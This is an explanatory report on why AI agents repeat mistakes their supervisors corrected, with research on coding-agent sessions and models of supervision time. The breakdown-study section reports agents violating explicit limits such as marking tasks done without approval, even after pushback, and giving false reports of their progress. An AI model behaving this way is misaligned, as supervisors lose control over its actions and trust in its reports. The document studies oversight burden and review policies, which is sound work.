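# Overseeing AI systems that do not retain their supervisors' corrections

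## Why a corrected AI system makes the same mistake again

AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs that predict how a text will continue, now write software, draft documents and sort email while a human supervisor checks their output. When the system makes a mistake, the supervisor gives it a correction, a message saying what it did wrong and what to do instead. The correction often works at once, but in many cases its effect lasts only for that session, meaning one continuous run of work or conversation. The mistake then returns in a later session, which is called recurrence, and the supervisor has to explain it again.

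Nyechiel (2026), in *Why Your AI Agent Keeps Making the Same Mistakes*, describes using an AI agent, a language model that can also act through tools such as email and files, to prepare briefs for meetings. Given only an email handle, the agent guessed a full name and put the wrong person's name in a brief. It did the same with a second handle in the same session. Nyechiel corrected the agent and it fixed the brief, but it guessed again in the next session.

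### What happens to the correction

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights and on the text in its context window. The weights are numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed after release. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can read at once. If θ stands for the weights and x for the text of the task, the probability of a particular output y is P(y | x; θ).

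In the first session, the input x included an unfamiliar email handle, and a made-up name was a likely output y. Nyechiel's correction, c, then entered the context window as more text. From that point the model was computing P(y | x, c; θ), and because c included an instruction not to guess, a guess became much less likely. The correction did not change the weights θ, and it was lost when the session ended. The next session started with a fresh window, the same weights and another handle, so the agent was back to P(y | x; θ), the function that had produced the first guess. Most systems choose their outputs partly at random, so the mistake may not recur every time, but it is as likely as it was before the correction.

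A model can improve considerably within a session. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model passage by passage. Its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it his versions, after which it starts to make good suggestions. By the end of the session it has learned a fair amount about his style, but it loses all of this when the session ends.

Much of the context lost between sessions was never an explicit instruction. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations*, a teaching page, gives the example of a user who asks late in a session for a clearer chart. That request may rely on earlier decisions about which data file holds the complete totals and whether the figures for 2026 cover only part of the year. A new session lacks these decisions unless someone wrote them into a file.

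An AI system can also lose a correction before the session ends. When its context window fills up, a coding agent replaces the older conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel found that Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an instruction given only in conversation may be missing after compaction, whereas the software rereads the project's main notes file from disk.

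### Facts, ways of working and limits

A remedy that works for one kind of correction may fail for another. Some corrections supply a fact, such as who a handle belongs to. Others change how the system does a task. Nyechiel told the agent to look names up in the directory, to search every page of an inbox instead of only the first, and to leave out em dashes. A third kind limits what the system may do, such as Nyechiel's rule that the agent must never mark a task as done and may only move it to review.

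A fact fits in a sentence and anyone can check it, though it may go out of date. A way of working has to carry over to cases the supervisor never mentioned, and the supervisor may not be able to put all of it into words. The email case has both in it. If the only thing that survives is the right name for one handle, the next unfamiliar handle will produce another guess. (Some corrections should not survive at all: "change this sentence" applies to one sentence.)

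Limits are different because they must hold every time. If an agent follows the review rule in most sessions but not all, its supervisor cannot trust that a finished task has been reviewed. Anthropic's documentation describes stored notes as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users to write a hook if they need to block an action regardless of what the model outputs. A hook is a small program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work and can stop the action. OpenAI's *Memories*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, likewise advises against keeping rules that must always apply only in automatic memories.

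### Where a lesson can be kept

In *Continual learning for AI agents* (2026), Harrison Chase of the agent-software company LangChain names the model, the harness and the context as three places where an agent can learn. The model means the weights. The harness is the software that drives the agent, together with the instructions and tools that every copy of the agent shares. The context is the instructions and other material that a user or organisation stores outside the harness to configure it. Context in this sense is narrower than the context window, which the material must enter before it can affect an answer. In Claude Code, Chase's example, the weights are those of a Claude model, the harness is the Claude Code program, and the context includes a user's file of standing instructions.

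Nyechiel's correction could go to any of the three. Someone could leave the agent a note to look names up. A programmer could change the software so that it fills in names from the directory and leaves the bare handle when it finds none. Or someone could fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of handles it should not guess names from.

### What current products carry over

By late 2026, the main assistants no longer start every session from nothing. Claude Code begins each session with a fresh context window, but Anthropic provides two ways to add saved information to it. The first is a file named CLAUDE.md, which the user writes and the software loads at the start. Anthropic suggests adding to it when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when users notice themselves typing a correction they typed last session, so the company clearly expects mistakes to recur. The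 second is auto memory, which consists of notes the model writes for itself. One of its four categories is for corrections and for approaches the user has confirmed. Auto memory is on by default in local sessions, and the notes stay on the user's machine.

ChatGPT's memory has changed more. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes the changes. In 2024 ChatGPT kept a list of saved notes, adding to it mainly when given a strong cue, such as an explicit request to remember something. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that compiles a memory from past chats, and in 2026 it introduced a stronger version of that process. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can correct the summary of what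 ChatGPT remembers, and OpenAI tells them that it does not keep every detail of every conversation.

Codex has a separate memory for preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, but the user has to enable it. GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that works inside software projects, stores facts about a project and the preferences of individual users. It checks a stored project fact against the current code before using it, and deletes entries unused for 28 days. Users originally had to switch this memory on, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that it was on by default for individual subscribers. Google's Gemini app can also use past chats, and Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes that setting as on by default for users in Canada.

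All these features return notes, summaries or pieces of old conversations to the context window without changing the model's weights. OpenAI may also train later models on chats from personal accounts whose owners allow it, but a supervisor cannot be sure that any particular correction will influence the next model.

A corrected system can repeat a mistake because it did not retain the correction or because it did not comply with it. Retention means that a correction survives into later sessions in a form the system can use, and it can fail without the supervisor noticing. Codex skips short sessions when it builds memories. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever comes first, and the model has to open the more detailed files itself. Compliance means acting on a retained correction. Claude tries to follow the instructions it reads, but Anthropic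 does not guarantee that it will, especially when they are vague or conflicting.

OpenAI's internal tests point to a similar gap. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that recall of facts rose from 67.9% in the 2025 system to 82.8% in the 2026 system, while adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Both improvements are large, but adherence, which depends on the model changing what it does, scored lower in both years. The two tests measure different things, so their scores are not strictly comparable, and OpenAI's examples concern matters like a user's camera or vegetarian diet rather than corrected mistakes at work.

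### Patel and Greenblatt on learning on the job

Patel's essay is the best-known argument that better notes would not be enough. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast, to do jobs such as tidying transcripts, picking clips to post and helping to write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, text-only tasks, and it bothered him that they stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but all he could do with a model was keep rewriting the instructions.

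Patel compares correcting these AI systems to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. Patel thinks no set of notes, however refined, would produce a saxophonist. For the same reason, he still hires people, and he estimated that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

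The saxophone analogy is strong for skills that are hard to describe and rather weak for everything else. A newcomer can follow an instruction like "Look the name up in the directory" from a note on the first day. So Patel's argument applies mostly to ways of working, and among those mostly to taste and judgement. It has much less force for facts. For a limit, what matters is whether anything enforces it.

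There may be a workaround even for matters of taste. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that if a few rewritten paragraphs are enough for the model to pick up Patel's taste in essays, Patel could start every session with a stack of them. He also suggests adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one purpose and loaded on top of a frozen model. For the lost optimisation, he proposes a code comment explaining why the optimisation is there, though he says he does not know whether this works yet. He notes that people are expensive to teach too, and that in many jobs a new employee does not pay for themselves for years.

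Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under Patel's essay. He agreed with much of it, including the rough date, but not with the claim that training a model is different in kind from how people learn. He guesses that people at work learn mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, sometimes based on a colleague's feedback and sometimes on their own judgement of the result. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, could use the same two signals. Current models are worse than people at self-verification, which means judging whether work is good by a standard that still holds up when training rewards whatever passes. They are also less sample-efficient, meaning they learn less from each piece of feedback. Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree, and models were improving at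 both. He thought fairly simple fine-tuning would probably have solved Patel's podcast problems, but nobody was offering it as an easy feature.

If Greenblatt is right, corrected mistakes should recur less often as training methods improve, even without a new idea. But supervisors notice the gap in sample efficiency. Nyechiel gave one correction, and a method that needs a thousand examples would not stop the name-guessing. Greenblatt also thought that weaknesses other than poor on-the-job learning held models back on most useful tasks in 2025. Usually the models were poor agents or were confused. As those weaknesses diminish, a failure to retain what the supervisor taught should matter more.

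Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on this kind of learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. As of August 2026, Patel still held, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, that AIs cannot do whole jobs as well as people if all they can do is write notes from one session to the next. He supported this with the saxophone example again. The intuition is good, but his first-hand evidence is one user's experience with the models of mid-2025, and neither he nor Greenblatt measured how often a corrected mistake comes back.

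### The oversight burden

The supervisor has to supply again whatever the system does not retain. This repeated work is part of what the software engineering researcher Gəruslu (2026), in *Human Oversight and Overload*, calls the oversight burden. He defines it as the cumulative effort that people put into reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating an AI system's output until it is fit for real use. It includes the time spent inspecting the output, looking for subtle errors and fitting new code to an existing design, as well as the mental effort of making sure the code is right. The burden grows with the size and vagueness of the request. An engineer can check a test for one small function at a glance, but a request for the complete backend of an online shop produces many lines of code that somebody has to read.

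The evidence for this is thin, as Gəruslu acknowledges. He gathered eight sources in the summer of 2025. Seven are by practitioners, mostly blog posts and similar pieces, and the one academic paper covers only cognitive overload, the strain of sifting through too many suggestions. His account of the oversight burden therefore relies on practitioners' experience and his own work with industry, and he does not claim to show how common or large the burden is. The definition is still useful, and it extends easily beyond software to the total human effort of checking, correcting and repairing an AI system's work.

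A correction that does not last adds to that total in two ways. The supervisor spends time repeating it, which is irritating but easy to notice. The supervisor also has to keep looking for the mistake. After the second wrong name, Nyechiel could not safely send out a meeting brief without checking every name in it.

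## How often corrected mistakes return

How much a supervisor has to keep checking depends on how often corrected mistakes come back. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because coding agents keep written logs and some developers publish theirs. The logs show how often developers object to an agent's work and whether the next session on the same project also goes wrong. Neither measure tracks whether a particular corrected mistake returns in later sessions.

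### Breakdowns in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Some developers worked in a code editor with an assistant such as Cursor, and others worked from the command line with an agent such as Claude Code. The researchers looked for breakdowns, which they defined as points where the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended and the developer objected in the chat. They did not count mistakes that the developer fixed without comment.

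The researchers had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole, since a complaint may only make sense alongside an instruction from several messages earlier. The model had to support every suspected breakdown with quotations. Its first pass reported far too many. When the researchers checked 100 records by hand, they found some that described problems the developer had never complained about, and others that attributed failures to the agent that could not be established from the log. A second pass compared each claim with its quotations and reduced the 29,896 episodes to 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine. Annotators also searched 30 sessions for missed episodes and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2.

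So the total is a fairly good count of the objections people typed. GPT-5.4 also labeled each episode by type and cause, but those labels are less reliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, it matched the experts 84% of the time on type and 72% on cause.

The most common type, at 38.33% of episodes, was violating an explicit constraint. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without waiting for approval, which is the limit Nyechiel had set. Some did so even after repeated pushback. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of these violations to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Lost context, where the agent failed to carry an earlier decision forward, accounts for only 4.30% of all episodes. Within a session, the usual problem seems to be that the agent has the instruction but does not act on it, though this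 conclusion depends on the weaker set of labels.

Breakdowns per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but constraint violations and agents' false reports about their own progress each made up a growing share of those that remained. A supervisor therefore has fewer mistakes to catch but less reason to believe an agent that reports a task as finished.

The logs show how the breakdown was resolved in only 1,504 episodes (9.33%), probably because developers report failures more readily than they confirm fixes. Among those episodes, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.49% and without it in 2.99%, and the developer took over in the rest. The 91.49% figure results partly from the method, which makes it weaker evidence that agents depend on correction. The researchers found episodes by looking for pushback, so an agent that noticed its own mistake before the developer objected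 would usually not appear in the data.

### After a session with a breakdown

Tang and colleagues also compared adjacent sessions in the same project. Breakdowns occurred in 51.9% of sessions that followed a session with at least one breakdown, compared with 33.6% of sessions that followed a session with none.

They then asked whether the same type of breakdown tends to follow itself. For this they used lift, which for a type A is

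lift = P(A in the next session | A in this session) / P(A in the next session).

A lift of 1 means that the type is no more likely than usual. The calculation covers only pairs of sessions that both had a breakdown. All seven types had a lift above 1. The highest was 4.10, for execution errors such as malformed commands and wrong file paths, followed by 1.61 for faulty code. If execution errors normally occurred in 5% of such sessions, a lift of 4.10 would raise that to about 20%. Execution errors made up only 2.87% of all episodes, however.

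One of the published examples suggests why execution errors repeat so much. A developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent joined two commands with "&&", which the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, does not accept. The developer pasted in the error message, and the agent ran the commands separately. If nobody wrote down the fix, the agent could easily use "&&" again in the next session, which would be recurrence in the strict sense. But the lift does not track individual mistakes, so it would also count a wrong file path on Monday and a malformed command on Tuesday, or two unrelated bugs, as a repetition.

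### Hard projects without forgetting

Tang and colleagues take the pattern to mean that problems recur until someone deals with their source. That may well be true, but differences between projects could produce the same numbers. Suppose half of all sessions belong to easy projects, where 20% of sessions have a breakdown, and half to hard projects, where 62% do. Suppose also that what happens in one session has no effect on the next. Out of 100 sessions of each kind, 82 will have a breakdown, 20 in easy projects and 62 in hard ones. The share of these followed by another breakdown is

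(20 × 0.20 + 62 × 0.62) / 82 = 51.8%.

For the 118 sessions without a breakdown, the same calculation gives 33.5%. Both figures almost exactly match the observed ones, though the calculation includes no corrections or forgetting. The two rates were invented to fit, so the match shows only that difficulty could explain the pattern. A developer who complains about everything would have the same effect as a hard project.

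People can remember their mistakes and still repeat them. *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026) followed 171 students through three exercises in arranging blocks of code. Of the 27 who chose the wrong type of exception (a signal that a program sends when something fails) in the first exercise, 63% made the same mistake later, compared with 35% of the other 144. Some of the 27 had presumably misunderstood the idea. Repeating a mistake more often than chance would predict is therefore weak evidence that a learner has lost a correction.

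### What developers type and what they delete

SWE-chat (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a growing public collection of coding sessions. Its September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. The sessions come from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs sessions and links them to the code they commit (save to the project's history).

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent on about another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. This is a lot of supervision, but the agent did not necessarily make a mistake in half of all turns, because pushback includes supplying information it lacked as well as rejecting work and reporting failures. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per turn in command-line sessions, about a tenth of that rate. They count a breakdown once, even if resolving it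 takes several messages, and discard doubtful cases, whereas Baumann and colleagues classify every message. Neither figure distinguishes new corrections from ones the developer had already given.

The committed code gives some idea of the corrections that chat logs miss. Of the code that agents wrote, only 59.4% survived into a commit, and users deleted 29.8%. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases. Some deletions will have come with a complaint, so the 29.8% is not a measure of silent fixes. But a developer who deletes bad code without comment leaves no correction for a researcher to count or for the agent to retain. If the agent writes the same code next week and the developer silently deletes it again, neither session's chat log will contain a correction.

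The people who publish their sessions are also unusual because they are early adopters working on public code. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Logs enter the dataset only with a commit, so work that a user abandoned entirely is missing. It is hard to say in which direction this skews the results, since enthusiasts may keep better notes for their agents than most people do, or may give them harder work. The two studies are not independent checks on each other, because 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed came from an early release of SWE-chat.

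### Running the same task again

Difficulty is easier to control in a laboratory, where researchers can give an agent an identical task several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on agents that operate a desktop computer. One agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, then, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If a supervisor corrects a failure on such a task and the next run succeeds, the supervisor may credit the correction when the success was only luck. The mistake may also return later even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

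Many failures recur when an agent repeats the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs overall, and in all three of its runs on 61.2% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 35% of them. On the remaining 38.8% of tasks, an average of 77% of runs failed. So an agent that has failed a task once will probably fail it again if nobody intervenes, and a study of recurrence has to compare its results with the rate of repeated failure without intervention.

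The same researchers tried passing on lessons from earlier runs. An automatic judge, told which runs had succeeded, wrote a plan to guide the next ones. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved three times out of three rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi 2.5's share rose from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round, then recovered to 66.2% after the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the judge missed some effects of Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code, and so gave it incomplete advice. A human supervisor might give better advice, but guidance from earlier runs evidently does not always improve results.

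Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks in web research and simulated customer service. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so five successes score 1 and four score 0.36. Consistency scores were low across all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases while accuracy rose. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that repeats the same mistake in every run counts as perfectly consistent.

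Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend that future work separate transient errors, which a retry can fix, from persistent ones, which reflect a systematic blind spot. Persistent errors are the better test of a correction because they would not have gone away by themselves. In the web research tasks, several models also did markedly worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Supervisors will rarely repeat a request word for word, so a correction that works only for the original wording is of little use.

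### Correct once, then test in a fresh session

To isolate recurrence, a researcher would let an agent make a mistake, correct it once, confirm that the correction worked, and close the session. The researcher would then open a new session and set a different task that could lead to the same mistake. In Nyechiel's case, the task would involve another unfamiliar email handle. Each test would need several runs because results vary by chance.

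The rate at which a corrected mistake returns means little without two other rates for comparison. Let r₀ be the rate of the mistake when nobody has ever corrected it, r₁ the rate when someone corrected it in an earlier session, and r₂ the rate when the correction is already in the context window as the new session starts. The correction's lasting benefit is r₀ − r₁. The difference r₁ − r₂ estimates how much failed retention adds to the rate, and r₂ measures how often the system fails to follow a correction it has in context. If the rates were 80%, 60% and 30%, for example, better memory could lower the rate of the mistake by at most 30 percentage points, from 60% to 30%.

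Several studies use parts of this design. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), on how chatbots reproduce perpetrators' language, corrects harmful answers and then resubmits the original prompts in new sessions, on the same day and a week later. In the first session, every model accepted every correction, including all 142 for ChatGPT 5.2. To pass that stage, a model only had to acknowledge the harm and agree with the criticism, which is much easier than answering differently next time.

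Most informal evidence lacks the comparison with r₀. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports that after a team wrote rules against nine kinds of error, none recurred in 74 checks. Even if the checks were independent, a true rate of up to about 4% would be compatible with that result. More seriously, there was no control group, so nobody knows how many of those errors would have occurred without the rules.

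*A-ProS* (2026) controls for difficulty by giving agents the same 47 programming problems with and without the history of their earlier attempts. Keeping the history made repeated failures 2.9 to 3.5 times less common. However, each attempt directly follows the last, and a failure counts as repeated whenever an automatic judge returns the same verdict, even if the underlying mistake is different.

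*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the full design. Its agents violated 68.4% of developers' past corrections when they had no record of them, and 57.5% when a memory system stored them. The test used only 29 checks, and some came from corrections that developers had needed to repeat, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work.

A larger test could build on *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which turns recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents, with a simulated user meant to respond as the original developer would. The study has already replayed 89 sessions with one agent told to repeat the actions the developer had objected to and another told to avoid them. A recurrence study could instead give one agent the developer's correction in an earlier session and count how often the simulated user has to object again. The simulated user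 would need improvement first, because in 52.2% of replays it asked for something the real developer never requested.

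## What repetition costs: a model of supervision time

Nobody has yet measured what share of corrected mistakes recur in ordinary work, but we can calculate how much supervision time a given rate would require. This report's own model, below, uses invented numbers to illustrate which parts of the oversight burden shrink when a system starts to retain corrections.

### One supervisor, no retention

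Suppose an agent can make K types of error, such as guessing a name from an email handle or searching only the first page of an inbox. Each type occurs with probability p in each session. The supervisor spends v minutes checking each session's work and catches each error with probability d. Correcting a caught error takes c minutes. If the supervisor misses an error, somebody later spends L minutes finding it and repairing the damage.

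An average session contains Kp errors. Each costs c with probability d and L with probability 1 − d, so the cost of n sessions is

n[v + Kp(dc + (1 − d)L)].

Let K = 10, p = 0.2, v = 10, d = 0.8, c = 5 and L = 60. The average session then has two errors, and each adds an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 minutes. With ten minutes of checking, a session takes 42 minutes on average, so 100 sessions take 70 hours. The hundredth session takes as long as the first on average, so the total grows without limit.

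Of the 70 hours, missed errors take 40, checking takes 16.7, and giving corrections takes 13.3. Repeating corrections may be the most irritating part of recurrence, but in this example it takes the least time. The split depends heavily on L. If each missed error took 10 minutes instead of 60, missed errors would take only 6.7 hours.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026), a framework for auditing agents before deployment, has a similar formula. The formula assigns a low cost to each decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost to each decision it passes to a person, and a penalty to each unreviewed mistake. It treats the agent as fixed, so correcting a mistake does not change the agent's later error rate.

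### When a correction removes the error

Now suppose that a correction removes its error type for good with probability r. (This r is a success rate, unlike the error rates r₀, r₁ and r₂ used earlier.) For an occurrence to be the last of its type, the supervisor has to catch it and the correction has to hold, which happens with probability rd. Otherwise the error will occur again and the supervisor is back at the start. The expected total number of occurrences, N, therefore satisfies

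N = 1 + (1 − rd)N, which gives N = 1/(rd).

The probability p no longer appears in the result, so given enough sessions, a common error and a rare one occur the same number of times on average. The value of p affects only how long that takes. With r = 0.9, an error type with p = 0.2 lasts about 7 sessions on average, and one with p = 0.01 lasts about 139. Over 100 sessions, the rare type would occur once on average without retention and about 0.7 times with it, so retention helps mainly with frequent errors.

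In the example, each type of error occurs 1/(0.9 × 0.8) = 1.39 times on average. The ten types produce about 14 errors instead of 200, and these take 3.7 hours to handle. Checking still takes 16.7 hours, more than four-fifths of the 20.4-hour total.

A value of r close to 1 is realistic for some facts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small software project with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a record of the decision, agents repeated the mistake in all five trials, and with the record they never did. The result was the same for a frontier model and a smaller one. Five trials are very few, but supplying a missing fact is about the easiest thing a note can do.

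### When the system follows a correction only sometimes

Corrections to ways of working are harder to make last. In the small test by Zhou and colleagues, the violation rate was 68.4% without any record of past corrections, 45.0% with the full set of rules in the context window, and 29.9% when an automatic checker also compared the agents' work with the relevant rules. If the rules lower p in the model by the same proportion from the first session, p falls from 0.2 to about 0.13, or to about 0.09 with the checker.

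| Hours over 100 sessions | Checking | Correcting | Missed errors | Total | Cost of the next session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retention | 16.7 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 42 min |
| Rules in context | 16.7 | 8.8 | 26.3 | 51.8 | 31 min |
| Rules with automatic checks | 16.7 | 5.8 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 24 min |
| Corrections remove the error (r = 0.9) | 16.7 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 20.4 | 10 min |

Partial compliance saves 18 hours with rules alone and 30 with automatic checks. But the errors never stop, so the total time lost to them grows with every session. The table also leaves out the time spent writing and maintaining the rules.

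Partial compliance has another, less obvious cost, because the supervisor still has to check. Let q be the expected number of errors in a session. Skipping the check costs qL, while checking costs v + q(dc + (1 − d)L). Checking is therefore worthwhile when

q > v / (d(L − c)),

which in the example is 10/44, or about 0.23 errors per session. Rules in context leave 1.3 errors per session and automatic checks leave 0.9, both far above that level. Violations would have to fall to about 8% before the supervisor could save time by not looking. Even this understates the value of checking when corrections can remove errors, since a caught error may also spare the supervisor later ones.

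### What it takes to check less

Once corrections hold, checking less saves the most additional time. In the example with r = 0.9, a supervisor who stopped checking after 30 sessions would spend about 10 hours in total instead of 20.4. By then, fewer than one in a hundred of the original error types would remain. But if a lost notes file or a replacement model undid all the corrections at that point, each unchecked session would take up 120 minutes, and the other 70 sessions would take up 140 hours. A supervisor who had kept checking would correct the errors again, and those 70 sessions would take up only about 15 hours. Before checking less, the supervisor therefore needs good evidence that the corrections have held and will continue to hold.

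A short run of sessions with no observed error can be weak evidence that a correction worked. A supervisor notices an uncorrected error with p = 0.2 and d = 0.8 in 16% of sessions, so even if the correction failed completely, there is a 17% chance of noticing nothing in ten sessions. Getting that chance below 5% takes 18 sessions, or 373 for an error with p = 0.01 and the same d.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes a similar calculation for agents that earn the right to act unattended. If every failure rate is equally plausible at first, ten clean runs still leave an 8.3% chance that the next one fails. Repeated actions on the same resource tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than independent trials would. A record may also be clean because the reviewer stopped the bad cases.

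That last problem affects any rule based on how often people make corrections. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent more autonomy one skill at a time, depending on the share of recent outputs that a human corrected. That share falls when the agent improves, but also when the supervisor stops noticing errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers a way to tell these causes apart by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. If a supervisor makes 0.4 corrections per session and catches 80% of the planted faults, the true rate is about 0.5 errors per session, provided the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones.

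Checking less does not have to mean checking nothing. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test a policy in which a person reviews only the cases where the agent is least confident. Their example is clinical audits. The agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states how confident it is. Answers above a confidence threshold go through, and the rest go to a person. If e is the share reviewed, a the success rate of unreviewed answers and h the success rate of review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

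R = (1 − e)a + eh.

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases, using half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. Without help, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed 39.2% of its cases reviewed, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. So two agents with nearly the same error rate can need quite different amounts of supervision.

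GLM-5.2 had the lowest review rate, 10.9%, and an estimated reliability of 76.2%. It did not qualify because, with only 375 test cases, the lower confidence bound on its reliability was 72.5%. When people review few cases, reliability depends almost entirely on the agent's own accuracy, which takes more data to establish.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review of these cases succeeds 90% of the time, but did not measure it. Under that assumption, no policy could do better than 90%, and every system needed review of more than nine in ten cases to reach a target of 85%. The method also depends on the agent being uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. If the agent were confident in a name it had guessed, the case would pass the threshold without review.

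They require new test runs after any material change to the agent, its software or its tools. A newly stored correction arguably counts as such a change. If so, each correction weakens the evidence for letting the system work unsupervised.

### Twenty supervisors with the same mistake

Most organisations have many supervisors, and their agents often run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Suppose 20 people each supervise one agent, and all the agents make the same ten types of error. If each correction helps only the person who gave it, the group sees each type about 28 times, or 20/(rd). If every correction reached everyone immediately, the group would see each type about 1.4 times.

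Sharing is slower in practice because people work in parallel, and several may meet the same error before anyone's correction arrives. If the group shares corrections after every round of 20 sessions, each type of error occurs about 4.2 times, and the time spent on errors falls from 74 hours to 11. The group still spends 333 hours on checking, the largest use of its time, because sharing corrections, like retaining them, does not reduce checking.

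People do seem to duplicate one another's corrections. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system at the software company SAP that collects lessons from individual developers' agents and shares them with others. Of the first 900 lessons, 417 (46.3%) added nothing to the shared store. Developers who reviewed some of these found that almost all repeated something already known. The review was preliminary, and lessons include discoveries as well as corrections, but the overlap seems to be large. The study does not yet show whether the shared store helps agents do better work. Sharing is also risky because one bad entry can mislead many agents.

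Public projects show something similar. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular projects and found instruction files for agents in 26.3% of them. About half of these projects tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Only 3.4% share a whole paragraph word for word with projects belonging to at least two other owners, so many teams seem to have written the same rule separately. However, a language model sorted the rules by subject, and its agreement with a human reviewer was limited. The files also don't usually record whether a rule began as a correction, since 74% of the instructions give no reason.

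Some teams copy rules from other projects or from templates. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of rule files for the Cursor code editor, found that 28.7% of lines also appeared in other projects, and that developers took some of these from public template collections. Copying saves the effort of writing a rule, but a copied rule may address a mistake that the new project's agent never makes.

A single reviewer who reads code from many colleagues' agents may also have to repeat corrections. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company about reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Among those who answered the relevant questions, 18% said they had to repeat feedback they had given on other pull requests at least half the time, and 23% said they saw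 the same kinds of mistakes at least that often.

The study's evidence on whether AI has made this worse is mixed. In interviews, developers said they saw repeated mistakes more often, because it was hard to get authors and their agents to learn from feedback. But in the survey, more people said such mistakes had become rarer (32%) than more common (24%). The researchers had recruited most interviewees because they had heavy review loads, so the survey probably better represents the typical developer.

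### Review time in practice

The model assumes the supervisor can spend ten minutes on every session, however many there are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company where the number of sessions outgrew the time available. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

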